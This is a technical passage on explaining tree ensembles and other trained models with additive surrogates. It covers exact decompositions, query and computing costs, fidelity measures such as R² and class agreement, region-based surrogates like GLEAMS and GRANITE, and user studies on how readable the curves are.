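In 2018, Bastian and Rabitz used a different method to decompose boosted ensembles under correlated inputs. They trained separate ensembles of depth one, two and three, and grouped the trees in each by the variables they used. They then weighted every group with a penalised regression. Finally, they made the groups hierarchically orthogonal, using the same linear algebra as for polynomial kernels, and added the terms for the same variables. Because the regression reweights the trees, the result describes the new combination and not any one of the original ensembles.

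The construction was tested on the Ishigami function, using 5,000 points and 1,000 trees per ensemble. The table gives each term's share of the variance, averaged over 50 runs.

| Term | True share | Depth 1 | Depths 1 and 2 | Depths 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| x₂ | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.24 | – | 0.19 | 0.20 |

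The main-effect shares were nearly right, but the interaction came out at 0.20 instead of 0.24, and x₃ received a small main effect that the function does not have. The decomposition may have misattributed part of the interaction, or the trees may have learned the interaction imperfectly, in which case 0.20 correctly describes them. The test cannot distinguish between these causes.

The decomposition was much more informative than a common importance measure, the share of samples that pass through each variable's splits. By that measure, x₃ was the most important variable, with a score of 0.40. Crediting every term of the decomposition to the variables it contains gave x₃ a score of 0.20, the lowest of the three and equal to the exact value. The trees need many splits on x₃ to reproduce its steep fourth power, but the number of splits is a poor measure of how much x₃ changes the output.

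Random forests did much worse. Bastian and Rabitz show this only in plots, and report that more trees, more data or deeper trees did not appear to help. Bénard also found larger errors with forests, and suggests this is because a forest considers one variable at a time when choosing splits. But boosted trees choose splits the same way, so this can be only part of the explanation. Boosting may do better because each new tree can correct errors left by the earlier trees.

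Bastian and Rabitz used 5,000 trees for each depth on Californian house prices. The table gives each term's structural share, which comes from its own variance, and its correlative share, which comes from its covariances with other terms.

| Term | Structural share | Correlative share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Latitude | 0.70 | −0.54 | 0.16 |
| Longitude | 0.66 | −0.52 | 0.14 |
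| Latitude and longitude | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The curves for latitude and longitude are by far the largest, but they mostly cancel. California's coast runs from north-west to south-east, so houses further north also tend to be further west. Moving up the state therefore lowers the contribution from one curve and raises the contribution from the other. A reader who looked at the latitude curve alone would expect much larger price differences between north and south than the model predicts for real houses. Because the two curves need to be read together, a single map of their sum plus the interaction would be easier to read than three separate plots.

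### Deep trees and jagged curves

The exact conversion becomes impractical as trees get deeper. A leaf whose path uses ten different variables contributes to 1,023 terms, and the table for a ten-way interaction has ten dimensions. Yang and colleagues stop at depth three and say that purifying interactions among four or more variables is difficult and sometimes impossible.

TreeHFD avoids the largest tables by ignoring high-order terms, but its least-squares problem also grows quickly with depth. For deep forests, Bénard therefore removes all splits below a chosen depth, replaces each removed branch with its average prediction, and applies the algorithm to the shortened trees. If the deep splits matter, the curves can match the shortened forest closely and still miss part of the original, so the analyst should compare the curves with the original forest's outputs.

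Curves built from trees are also step functions, with a jump at every threshold. Bastian and Rabitz smoothed theirs by fitting a sum of a few sine and cosine waves, which suits the Ishigami function because its true curves are waves. Most of the small jumps are accidents of training, so smoothing them helps readers learn about the process behind the data. But it can mislead readers who want to explain the model, because the model's predictions do jump at those thresholds. For example, a rejected applicant whose income is just below a threshold needs to see the jump. Plotting the smooth curve over the steps serves both purposes.

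The scale of the terms depends on the type of ensemble. A boosted classifier adds up log-odds, so its curves and surfaces are in log-odds. A random forest usually averages probabilities, so its exact terms add up only on the probability scale. Converting the average to log-odds creates new interactions, and the leaf formula no longer applies.

All of these calculations require the splits and leaf values. Most open-source packages provide them, but, as Bénard notes, some proprietary tools do not. An auditor who can't see them has to fit a surrogate to the ensemble's outputs.

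## Counting the queries and the computing time

The number of queries determines which methods an auditor can use on a model behind a slow or paid service, and how long an analyst waits for results from a model on their own computer. The counts below are for a model with 20 variables, plots with 20 grid values per variable, and 1,000 background rows (the rows that partial dependence averages over).

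### Queries for each method

Each point on a partial dependence curve takes one query per background row, so a curve takes 20,000 queries and all 20 curves take 400,000. One surface has 400 grid points and takes 400,000 queries. Surfaces for all 190 pairs take 76 million queries, but an analyst who has narrowed the list to ten pairs needs only 4 million.

Cuts through an anchor point take one query per grid point, or about 400 for the curves and 76,000 for the surfaces. Accumulated local effects take two queries per row for each curve and four per row for each surface, regardless of the number of intervals. The totals are 40,000 for the curves and 760,000 for the surfaces. These surfaces will be noisy, however, because 1,000 rows spread over 400 cells average 2.5 rows per cell.

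The H-statistic takes more queries than the surfaces because its formula evaluates partial dependence at the data rows instead of on a grid. With N rows, each curve and each surface takes N² queries, so 20 curves and 190 surfaces take 210 million queries at N = 1,000. Using 30 rows, as Inglis and colleagues did, reduces the total to 189,000 but makes the scores less reliable.

Regression can fit all the curves and surfaces from one sample of queries. The sample must contain more queries than there are coefficients, and ten per coefficient is a reasonable starting point. At that rate, 20 curves need 2,000 queries, and adding ten surfaces raises the total to 12,000.

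A fitted surrogate can also provide partial dependence without further queries to the trained model. Averaging directly over N rows at M grid points takes N × M evaluations, but a Friedman function tree needs about M + αN, where α is the fraction of its terms that combine plotted variables with averaged-out ones. For one surface in the example, this reduces the number of evaluations from 400,000 to at most 1,400.

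### From queries to time

A kernel machine's time per query grows in proportion to its number of stored points. With 5,000 stored points and 20 variables, each query requires 5,000 kernel values, computed from 100,000 differences between coordinates. A computer that calculates 100 million kernel values per second can therefore answer 20,000 queries per second. The table compares this with a remote service that answers ten queries per second.

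| Calculation | Queries | Kernel machine on own computer | Remote service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts, 20 curves | 400 | 0.02 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Regression, 20 curves and 10 surfaces | 12,000 | 0.6 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Cuts, 190 surfaces | 76,000 | 4 seconds | 2 hours |
| Partial dependence, 20 curves | 400,000 | 20 seconds | 11 hours |
| Accumulated local effects, 190 surfaces | 760,000 | 38 seconds | 21 hours |
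| Partial dependence, 190 surfaces | 76 million | 1 hour | 88 days |
| H-statistic, 190 pairs | 210 million | 3 hours | 8 months |

Even the slowest calculation finishes in an afternoon on the analyst's own computer, but an auditor with only remote access has to choose among cuts, regression and a few partial dependence plots.

A tree ensemble's time per query grows with the number of trees and their depth, because the input passes one split per level in each tree. With 500 trees of depth ten, a query takes at most 5,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 100,000 differences the kernel machine computes. The number of leaves hardly affects the time, because a query reaches only one leaf per tree, even though a tree of depth ten can have 1,024.

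### The sampling error of a curve

If the output at a grid value v has standard deviation s(v) across the N background rows, the partial dependence at v has a standard error of s(v)/√N. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rows.

The estimated shape of a curve is often more precise than its level. If the analyst uses the same background rows at every grid value, an unusually high-scoring set of rows raises the whole curve but leaves its shape almost unchanged. The error in the shape depends on how much the difference in predictions between two grid values varies from row to row.

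The Ishigami function, sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁, shows when this helps. The table gives standard errors for 1,000 background rows.

| Difference in height | True value | Same rows at both values | Fresh rows at each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ from 0 to π/2 | 7 | 0 | 0.12 |
| x₁ from 0 to π/2 | 2.95 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| x₁ from −π/2 to π/2 | 5.90 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Using the same rows makes the error for x₂ zero, because x₂ has no interactions. For x₁, the benefit depends on which two points the analyst compares. It disappears when the points are −π/2 and π/2, because a row with a large x₃⁴ raises the output at one point and lowers it at the other.

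An analyst should also use the same rows to compute a surface and its two curves. If the model contains no interaction between the two variables, subtracting the curves from the surface then leaves a perfectly flat surface, even with only a few rows. If the rows differ, sampling error can look like a weak interaction.

Spreading the queries more evenly than random draws can reduce the number needed. Low-discrepancy sequences, such as Sobol′ sequences, spread them evenly across all the variables together. For smooth functions of a few variables, the error with N queries then falls almost in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N. The advantage is smaller for functions with jumps, such as tree ensembles.

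The saving is easier to calculate for Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into N equally likely intervals and places one point in each. The average of any one-variable function is then almost exact, so nearly all the remaining error comes from interactions. The squared error of the estimated mean output is roughly its value under random sampling multiplied by one minus the order-1 share. This factor is 0.24 for the Ishigami function, so 1,000 Latin hypercube points give about the same accuracy as 4,100 random ones. The saving is even greater for the x₁ curve, because fixing x₁ leaves a sum of separate functions of x₂ and x₃.

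Both schemes generate artificial inputs and, in their basic form, assume the variables are independent. They save nothing for an analyst who wants to average over real rows.

### Counting coefficients

With ten coefficients per curve and 100 per surface, a surrogate with 20 curves and all 190 pairwise surfaces has 19,200 coefficients. Keeping only ten of the surfaces reduces this to 1,200. The time to solve the least-squares equations grows roughly with the cube of the number of coefficients, so the full surrogate takes about 4,000 times as long.

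Since the effects that a surrogate leaves out act like noise in the fit, its fidelity depends on the number of queries per coefficient. For least squares without a penalty, with p coefficients and several times as many queries n, the expected fidelity on new inputs is roughly

R² ≈ R²max − (1 − R²max) p/n,

where R²max is the highest value that the chosen terms allow. Suppose ten pairs give a maximum of 0.95. With 12,000 queries, the surrogate should reach about 0.945. If including all 190 pairs would raise the maximum to 0.97, the analyst would need 192,000 queries to keep the same ratio of queries to coefficients. The gain of about 0.02 would require 16 times as many queries, which is a good reason to screen the pairs first.

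Categorical variables can make some surfaces much larger. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, a pair of variables with m and n categories has (m − 1)(n − 1) coefficients, so a surface for 50 states and 30 occupations has 49 × 29 = 1,421. If all the inputs are categorical and there are only a few thousand combinations, an analyst can query every combination and avoid sampling error. The paper puts the practical limit for solving the full system at about 10,000 combinations.

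Polynomials can describe smooth effects with fewer coefficients than splines. *Structured Neural Chaos* (Corona Guevara and Hu, 2026) explains the standard method, polynomial chaos expansion, which writes a function of independent inputs as a weighted sum of uncorrelated polynomials. Each term's share of the variance can then be computed from the squared coefficients, with no further sampling. The drawback is the number of terms, which is (d + p)!/(d! p!) for d variables and a maximum degree of p, or 53,130 for 20 variables and degree five. Keeping only the polynomials that contain at most two variables reduces this to 2,001.

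Corona Guevara and Hu also leave out interactions among more than two inputs, but they replace the fixed polynomials with small neural networks. They report accurate estimates of the variance shares with much less computation than Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the shares by random sampling.

Polynomials suit kernel machines with wide Gaussian kernels better than they suit tree ensembles. For an input that is uniform over its range, a polynomial of degree five reproduces more than 99.9% of the variance of one full sine wave, but only 90% of the variance of a single jump in the middle of the range. Raising the degree to nine increases the share for the jump to only 94%.

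### How the number of queries grows with dimension

*Selected aspects of tractability analysis* (2024) defines the curse of dimensionality as exponential growth in the number of measurements needed for a given accuracy as the number of variables increases. Smoothness alone does not prevent it. In *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions*, Tyagi and Vybiral (2018) cite a lower bound for functions of d variables with s continuous derivatives. Guaranteeing an error of at most δ everywhere takes at least on the order of δ^(−d/s) queries. For 20 variables, two derivatives and an error of 0.1, this is 10¹⁰. Even infinitely differentiable functions can require on the order of 2^(d/2) queries, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 variables.

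The growth is much slower if f is a sum of a few curves and a few surfaces, even if the analyst does not know which variables they involve. Tyagi, Kyrillidis and colleagues prove this for functions with three continuous derivatives in *Algorithms for Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions* (2016). At any input, most of the first derivatives and mixed second derivatives of such a sum are zero. Their algorithms measure small changes in the output along random directions. Each change combines many derivatives, and the algorithms identify the nonzero ones with compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a long list of mostly zero numbers from a small number of random combinations.

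Tyagi and Vybiral replace the derivatives with larger changes, so each term may have kinks but no jumps. To find the main effects, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a value v and give each variable a random sign.
2. Query the model with every "plus" variable at v and every "minus" variable at zero, which serves as the anchor.
3. Swap the two groups, query again and subtract. The result is the sum of all the curves at v, each multiplied by its variable's sign.
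4. Repeat with new random signs, and use compressed sensing to find the individual curves' values at v.
5. Repeat for other values of v, and keep every variable whose curve is clearly different from zero somewhere.

For example, if the signs for three variables are plus, minus and plus, the difference is f₁(v) − f₂(v) + f₃(v). The method for pairs is similar but uses four queries per measurement.

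The table gives the order of magnitude of the number of queries. Here k is the number of variables that matter, ρ is the largest number of pairs that share a variable, s₁ is the number of main effects, and s₂ is the number of pairs.

| Algorithm | Exact outputs | Outputs with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and colleagues, estimating second derivatives one row at a time | kρ(log d)³ | ρ⁵k²(log d)⁴ |
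| Tyagi and colleagues, estimating all second derivatives together | kρ(log d)² | ρ⁵k⁵(log d)³ |
| Tyagi and Vybiral | s₂ log(d²/s₂) log d + s₁ log(d/s₁) | The same, with a larger constant |

The number of variables appears only inside logarithms. With ten true pairs, going from 20 to 2,000 variables multiplies the pair term in the last row by about nine, while the number of possible pairs grows more than 10,000-fold.

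These methods are useful for hundreds of variables but not for 20. If there are ten true pairs and 400 grid points per surface, and the unspecified constant in Tyagi and Vybiral's result is 1, finding the pairs among 20 variables would take about 300,000 queries, while cuts for all 190 pairs would take 76,000. With 1,000 variables, the method would take about 1.8 million queries, compared with 200 million for cuts.

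After identifying the relevant terms, the analyst needs more queries to estimate them. Tyagi and colleagues show that with n queries per term, the error falls as n⁻³ for a curve in a variable that belongs to no pair and as n^(−3/2) for a surface. To reach the same accuracy, a surface therefore needs roughly the square of the number of queries such a curve needs, for example 400 instead of 20.

Tyagi and colleagues also tested their algorithms on simulated functions with up to about 1,000 variables. The number of queries grew slowly with the number of variables, as the theory predicts. Adding random noise to the outputs increased the number of queries about a hundredfold, mainly because the algorithms had to repeat each query and average the results. Repetition would not help with a trained model that rounds its scores, because the same input always gives the same rounded score.

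Neither set of guarantees covers tree ensembles, because their outputs jump. Tyagi and Vybiral need smoothness to ensure that their grid does not miss a narrow peak, but a tree ensemble can have an effect confined to an interval narrower than the grid spacing. The queries in their method also set all the variables to zero or to one of a few shared values, so the queries can be very different from any row of real data.

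Trained models also usually contain weak higher-order interactions. Tyagi and Vybiral allow for small errors in the outputs, but these must be well below the size of the weakest effect the algorithm is meant to find. Rieger and Wendland (2024), in *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension*, split f into a low-order part and a small remainder. They fit the low-order part by penalised least squares using the values of f, since nobody can observe the low-order part alone. With specially placed points, the number of queries needed for the low-order part grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Their error bound also includes the size of the remainder, so more queries cannot guarantee an error below that level.

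### When to stop

The theoretical rates contain constants that an analyst seldom knows, so repeating the calculation is a more practical way to decide whether the sample is large enough:

1. Calculate the curves and surfaces from one sample. Draw a fresh sample of the same size and repeat everything, including the selection of pairs.
2. Centre both versions of each term and find the typical (root mean square) difference between them.
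3. Average the two versions. The sampling error of the average is about half of the typical difference.
4. Stop if this error is too small to affect how anyone would read the plot. Otherwise, increase the sample and repeat.

If each version has a sampling variance of σ², their difference has a variance of 2σ² and their average has a variance of σ²/2, which is a quarter as large, so the average's standard error is half the typical difference. For example, if the age curves from two samples of 1,000 rows typically differ by 0.2 in log-odds, their average has an error of about 0.1. Reducing this to 0.05 takes four times as many rows, or 8,000 in total. An analyst who has no more real rows can split the existing ones in half and compare the halves in the same way.

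If the two samples produce different lists of pairs, the analyst should compare the strengths of the pairs that changed. Two weak pairs that swap places near the cut-off hardly affect the surrogate, but a strong pair that appears in only one list means the sample is too small for screening.

The samples can agree even when both calculations contain the same error. Two sets of cuts through the same anchor agree perfectly even if they describe the rest of the model poorly, and two heavily penalised regressions can smooth away the same jump. The analyst should also repeat the calculation with a different anchor, a finer grid or a lighter penalty.

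## Measuring how closely the surrogate follows the model

To measure fidelity, the analyst draws inputs that were not used in the fit, evaluates both the model f and the surrogate g on them, and compares the outputs. Repeating a calculation shows only whether the result is stable, and a stable surrogate can still follow the model poorly.

### Four measures and what they miss

- R² is the fraction of the model's output variance that the surrogate reproduces.
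- Class agreement is the fraction of inputs to which the model and the surrogate assign the same class.
- The largest error is the biggest gap between f and g on the fresh inputs. With 1,000 independent inputs, the analyst can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of inputs from the same distribution have a bigger gap.
- Error by region is any of these measures calculated for one part of the data, such as one age group.

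Fresh inputs matter because least squares fits the coefficients to the particular queries used. Suppose the chosen terms have 1,200 coefficients and could reach an R² of 0.80. If they are fitted on 12,000 queries, R² will be about 0.82 on those queries and 0.78 on new ones.

Class agreement can be high even when the surrogate's probabilities are badly wrong. Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability of default for 100 applicants and rejects anyone above 0.5. A surrogate that returns 0.10 for everybody agrees with the model's decision on every applicant the model accepts, even those whose estimated probability is far from 0.10.

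| Applicants | Model's probability | Surrogate's probability | Same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 35 | 0.45 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.10 | No |

The surrogate reproduces 95% of the model's decisions, but its R² is −0.32, so always returning the model's average output would be more accurate. It rates 35 applicants as safe when the model's output for them is just below the cut-off. Conversely, if the model gives 30 applicants a probability of 0.49 and the surrogate gives them 0.51, the two decisions differ for every applicant, although each error is only 0.02.

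### Groups that the average hides

A high overall R² can hide a group that the surrogate describes badly. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 10 points among 95% of people and 5 points among the other 5%, with the same mean in both groups. The surrogate's mean squared error is 2 in the large group. In the small group, it returns the group's average for everyone, so its R² there is 0, but the overall R² is still 0.97.

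Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, fitted additive surrogates to the decisions of neural networks on four datasets. They compared how often the surrogate and the network assigned the same class across groups defined by sex or race. On data about law students, the surrogate's ranking of students closely matched the network's classifications, with an AUC of 0.93, but class agreement for the lowest of five racial groups was 13.5 percentage points below the average. On the other three datasets, which had only two groups each, the group with the lowest agreement was at most 1.2 points below the average. The group with the lowest agreement was not always a minority.

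Drawing equal numbers of rows from each group did not reliably reduce the gaps when Balagopalan and colleagues tried it with small decision trees as surrogates. They also prove that a surrogate's error in the difference between two groups' average outputs equals the difference between its average errors for the two groups. This matters to anyone who judges a model's fairness from its surrogate. For example, suppose a model approves 60% of men and 50% of women. If the surrogate's approval rate is 1 point too high for men and 6 points too high for women, it shows a difference of 5 points instead of 10.

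### The same surrogate on different inputs

A fidelity score applies only to the distribution of inputs on which the analyst measured it. The table shows how much the score can differ between distributions for the function 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the inputs are standard normal and have a correlation of 0.5. It gives the R² of two additive surrogates, one fitted to the correlated rows and the other to the same rows after shuffling each column.

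| Surrogate fitted to | R² on correlated rows | R² on shuffled rows |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated rows | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| Shuffled rows | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The surrogate fitted to correlated rows approximates x₁x₂ with squared terms, and this approximation fails once shuffling removes the correlation between the two inputs. Reporting only "R² = 0.89" would mislead a reader who wants to know what the model predicts for unusual combinations of inputs.

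Fidelity can also vary within one dataset. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes, and approximated it with a linear surrogate. R² was about 0.65 in the middle range and in the top tenth of incomes, but 0.29 in the bottom tenth. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network's strongly non-linear behaviour at low incomes. The drop may also be partly due to how R² is calculated, since it divides the surrogate's squared error by the variance of the model's output in the region. Where the outputs vary little, even small errors produce a low R², so an analyst should also report the typical error in the output's own units.

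These measures compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's, not with the true labels. In another of Eshbaugh's tests, on medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions but 0.67 against the actual costs.

### Finding the cause of a low score

The surrogate's errors are not random noise, so the analyst can look for patterns in them, in the following order.

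| Cause | Check on the errors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few queries | R² is clearly higher on the fitted queries than on fresh ones | More queries or fewer terms |
| Over-smoothing | The average error changes along a single variable | A lighter penalty or more flexible curves |
| Omitted pair | The average error is near zero along each variable, but not in the cells of a two-variable grid | A surface for that pair |
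| Higher-order terms | The average error is near zero in every such grid, but individual errors are large and a flexible model can predict them on fresh inputs | Separate surrogates for different regions |

The order matters because, as with FAST, a curve that is too stiff can produce false pairs. The last two checks are easiest to follow in an example. Take the model

f(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃,

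where each variable is −1 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the others. The three terms have variances of 9, 4 and 1. The best additive surrogate is 3x₁, with an R² of 9/14, or 0.64. Its errors average zero at each value of each variable, but in the four cells of the grid for x₂ and x₃ they average 2 or −2. Adding that surface raises R² to 0.93. Every remaining error is then 1 or −1, although the errors average zero in every cell of every two-variable grid. Only averages over all eight combinations of the three variables reveal the three-way term.

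Fitting a boosted ensemble to the errors usually detects higher-order terms, but it could miss this one because no split on one or two of the variables reduces the error. *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions* (2021) builds a similar check into the model. It adds one higher-order term to the curves and surfaces and treats high importance for that term as a warning against relying on the rest.

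*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) proposes a formal test for choosing the number of queries. The analyst fits surrogates with different structures to artificial queries and tests whether the best one outperforms the others by more than chance would explain. If it does not, the analyst draws a larger sample and repeats the comparison. This reduces the risk of choosing a structure that would change with another sample.

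### Low-order surrogates for dependent inputs

The estimator that gave Ferrere and colleagues their XGBoost results needs only input rows and the model's outputs. Its building blocks extend the exact formula for categorical inputs, which divides by the frequency of each combination, to continuous variables. For a pair, each block has the form

φ(x₁, x₂) = L(x₁) M(x₂) / p(x₁, x₂),

where p is the joint density of the pair, and L and M are Legendre polynomials. These are standard polynomials on the interval from −1 to 1, and all of them except the constant integrate to zero.

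Dividing by the density p makes each block φ uncorrelated with every function h of x₁ alone. The average of φh over the data is the integral of φhp. The density cancels, leaving the integral of L(x₁)h(x₁) times the integral of M(x₂), and the second integral is zero. The same argument works for functions of x₂, so the blocks satisfy hierarchical orthogonality however the inputs are correlated.

The procedure has five steps:

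1. Standardise each variable and squeeze it into the interval from −1 to 1.
2. Estimate the density of each variable and each pair from the rows, replacing very small values with a minimum, usually 0.01.
3. Calculate all the blocks on every row, using polynomials of degree ten or lower. Eight variables and all their pairs give up to 2,881 blocks, including the constant.
4. Select blocks with a stepwise method that penalises each additional block.
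5. Fit the selected blocks to the model's outputs by least squares.

Ferrere and colleagues applied this to XGBoost, to a neural network with three hidden layers, and to two kinds of models that are already sums of low-order terms. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up curves and selected surfaces, ten of them here, all built from small trees. A neural additive model (NAM) has one small network per variable and no interactions. The table gives the R² of the estimated decomposition against each model's outputs. An asterisk marks fits with curves only.

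| Dataset | XGBoost | Neural network | EBM | NAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | – |
| California house prices | 0.86 | 0.88* | 0.89 | 0.94* |
| Census incomes | 0.91* | 0.94* | 0.90* | – |
| Electrical grid | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00* |
| Diabetes | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00* |
| Superconductivity | 0.86* | 0.89* | 0.88* | – |

The last two columns help explain the first two. A NAM has no interactions, so a perfect estimator would reproduce it exactly with curves. On the house prices, this estimator reached only 0.94 for the NAM and 0.89 for the EBM, which contains nothing beyond pairs. Most of the 14% of variance missing for XGBoost on that dataset could therefore come from the estimator, as the comparison with TreeHFD suggested. Analysts can calibrate a surrogate method this way by first applying it to a model with a known additive structure.

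Ferrere and colleagues calculated R² on the whole dataset, including the rows used for fitting. This should make little difference with 10,000 rows or more. But the diabetes data have only 768 rows and the pairwise fits had 741 candidate blocks, so the R² of 0.99 for the neural network may be too high.

They give three reasons why R² stays below 1: the decomposition omits higher-order interactions, the estimator is deliberately simple, and reproducing the last few per cent of the variance is undesirable because it would make the curves noisy. The third reason makes sense for a reader who wants the general pattern but is less convincing for an auditor, who has to explain the noise too.

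The estimated terms were close to hierarchically orthogonal. Excluding surfaces that accounted for less than 1% of the output variance, the largest correlation between a surface and one of its own curves was below 0.1 on every dataset. On a laptop, the calculation took about 11 seconds for XGBoost on the house prices and 0.6 seconds for the curves on census incomes.

Ferrere and colleagues ranked the variables by the average size of their main effects and again by the average size of their Shapley values. Over five datasets, the mean rank correlation was 0.91 for XGBoost with TreeSHAP. For the neural network it was 0.93 with both KernelSHAP, a sampling method for any model, and DeepSHAP, a method for neural networks. The lowest correlation was 0.76, for XGBoost on bike rentals. There, the day of the week accounted for 1.5% of the total by main effects but 9.9% by TreeSHAP, probably because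 Shapley values include a share of the interaction between day and hour.

The comparisons with TreeHFD and with the EBM's and NAM's own curves were visual. The age curve for census incomes closely matched TreeHFD's, particularly at ages with plenty of data. On a synthetic function with known terms, the estimator recovered the correct curves and assigned almost no effect to an irrelevant variable. This was an easy test because the correlation between inputs was only 0.17.

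The theory assumes continuous inputs, but some variables in the real data, such as whether a day is a holiday, take only two values. Ferrere and colleagues give no error bounds for the estimated terms and describe the estimator as a proof of concept.

### Fitting a separate surrogate in each region

When interactions cause low fidelity, the analyst can split the input space and fit a simple surrogate in each region. In the earlier example of 3x₁x₂, where x₂ is −1 or 1, splitting on x₂ leaves 3x₁ in one region and −3x₁ in the other, so a single curve fits exactly in each region.

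Interactions that change gradually need more regions. For the Ishigami function, splitting x₃ at −2.4 and 2.4 and fitting an additive surrogate in each of the three regions raises R² from 0.76 to 0.95. Adding a single pairwise surface to the additive surrogate instead raises it to 1.

Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, build a surrogate from linear models in rectangular regions:

1. Set a lower and upper limit for each variable, spread query points evenly over the resulting box with a Sobol′ sequence, and record the model's outputs.
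2. Fit a linear model to all the points.
3. Sort the points along each variable and keep a running total of how strongly they pull the linear model's coefficients away from their fitted values. The total is largest where the model's behaviour changes most, so split there, on the variable with the largest total.
4. Repeat within each part until the linear model has an R² above 0.95 or too few points remain.

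The explanation for a prediction is then the coefficients in its region, and the region's boundaries show where that explanation applies. On two toy functions made of linear pieces, the average R² within regions was 1 and 0.98.

LIME fits a separate linear model around each prediction. For trained models, Visani and colleagues ranked the variables by coefficient size and by how much the model's output changed when each one varied, then measured how well the two rankings matched. The table gives the average rank correlations for XGBoost, with variables varying either within the region or over their full range.

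| Dataset and range | LIME | SHAP | Partial dependence | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, region | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Wine, full | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| House sales, region | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| House sales, full | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Parkinson's, region | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Parkinson's, full | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

The results are mixed, and worse for neural networks on the two datasets with more variables, where the correlation within regions was −0.19 on house sales and 0.01 on the Parkinson's data. Visani and colleagues attribute this to the number of variables and expect more query points to help. They give the number of points as 15, too few for even one split, so they probably mean 2¹⁵, or 32,768. The scores measure rankings of variables, not fidelity. The XGBoost trees had a maximum depth of two, so an analyst with access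 to them could have converted the ensemble exactly into curves and surfaces without any regions.

GRANITE, the 2026 method of Herbinger and colleagues, chooses regions by comparing two explanations that would match if there were no interactions. One version compares each row's individual conditional expectation curve with the partial dependence curve. The algorithm tries splits on every variable, keeps the one that most reduces the total difference, and repeats this within each resulting region.

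On the bike rental data, the first split separated working days from other days. The table shows the percentage of the original disagreement that remained on test data as levels of splits were added. Three levels give up to eight regions.

| Model | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |

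These percentages are related to R² but are not R² values. If the inputs are independent and the model has only pairwise interactions, the squared disagreement is twice the interaction variance. Reducing it to 4% of its original value would then raise an additive surrogate's R² from, for example, 0.70 to 0.99. The inputs in the bike rental data are correlated, so this is only a rough guide. Herbinger and colleagues also used GRANITE to reduce the disagreement between partial dependence and conditional means, which comes from correlation between inputs. With three levels of splits, 11% of this disagreement remained for gradient boosting and 16% for the random forest.

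GRANITE can also keep pairwise interactions and split the data only to remove higher-order ones, which suits a pairwise surrogate. On the bike data, this version split on whether it was a working day and kept an interaction between hour and temperature in each region. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth effects may need many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read.

### How much a reader can follow

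With ten variables, a surrogate split into eight regions has 80 curves, while a full pairwise surrogate has 10 curves and 45 surfaces. A reader needs only the ten curves for the relevant region to understand a single prediction, but has to compare all 80 to understand the whole model.

Surfaces are harder to read than curves. In the user study for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-specialists, only a few participants could correctly interpret a heatmap of two interacting variables. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested an alternative that draws a separate curve for each region of the interacting variables. Twenty-five people answered questions about the effect of the hour on bike rentals, using both this format and a main-effect curve with heatmaps. They answered more accurately with the separate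 curves, as did the subgroup of 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert in machine learning. But the study did not balance the order of the two formats, so practice may explain part of the difference. Across 24 datasets, the method added only about eight curves to an additive model, though a variable that interacts with many others can still have too many curves to read easily.

The shape of a curve also matters. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading 144 curves on a scale from 1 to 9. The number of kinks, meaning local peaks and troughs, explained 86% of the variance in the average ratings through the formula

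effort = 1.724 + 1.377 ln(1 + number of kinks).

A curve with 4 kinks has a predicted effort of 3.9, and one with 50 kinks has 7.1. A jagged curve that follows every step of a tree ensemble may therefore be more faithful but harder to read than a smooth one. The ratings probably understate the difficulty for the general public, because the researchers excluded 26 recruits who failed a graph-reading test.

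Longer written explanations also take more time to use. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), introducing new concepts added around 20 seconds to the time people needed to answer a question correctly, and lengthening the explanation added around 10.

These studies do not show how many curves and surfaces a person can follow at once, and Kruschel and colleagues say they did not test this. An analyst can report R² after adding each term so readers can decide where to stop. A tenth surface that raises R² from 0.960 to 0.965 is probably not worth including, unless it corrects large errors for a particular group of people.

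## Deciding between a surrogate and an additive model trained on the data

An additive surrogate can have exactly the same form as an additive model trained on the data, but the analyst fits the surrogate to a trained model's outputs in order to explain that model. An additive model fitted to recorded outcomes is readable and can make the predictions itself, so an organisation that uses one does not need a surrogate.

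### Rudin's objection

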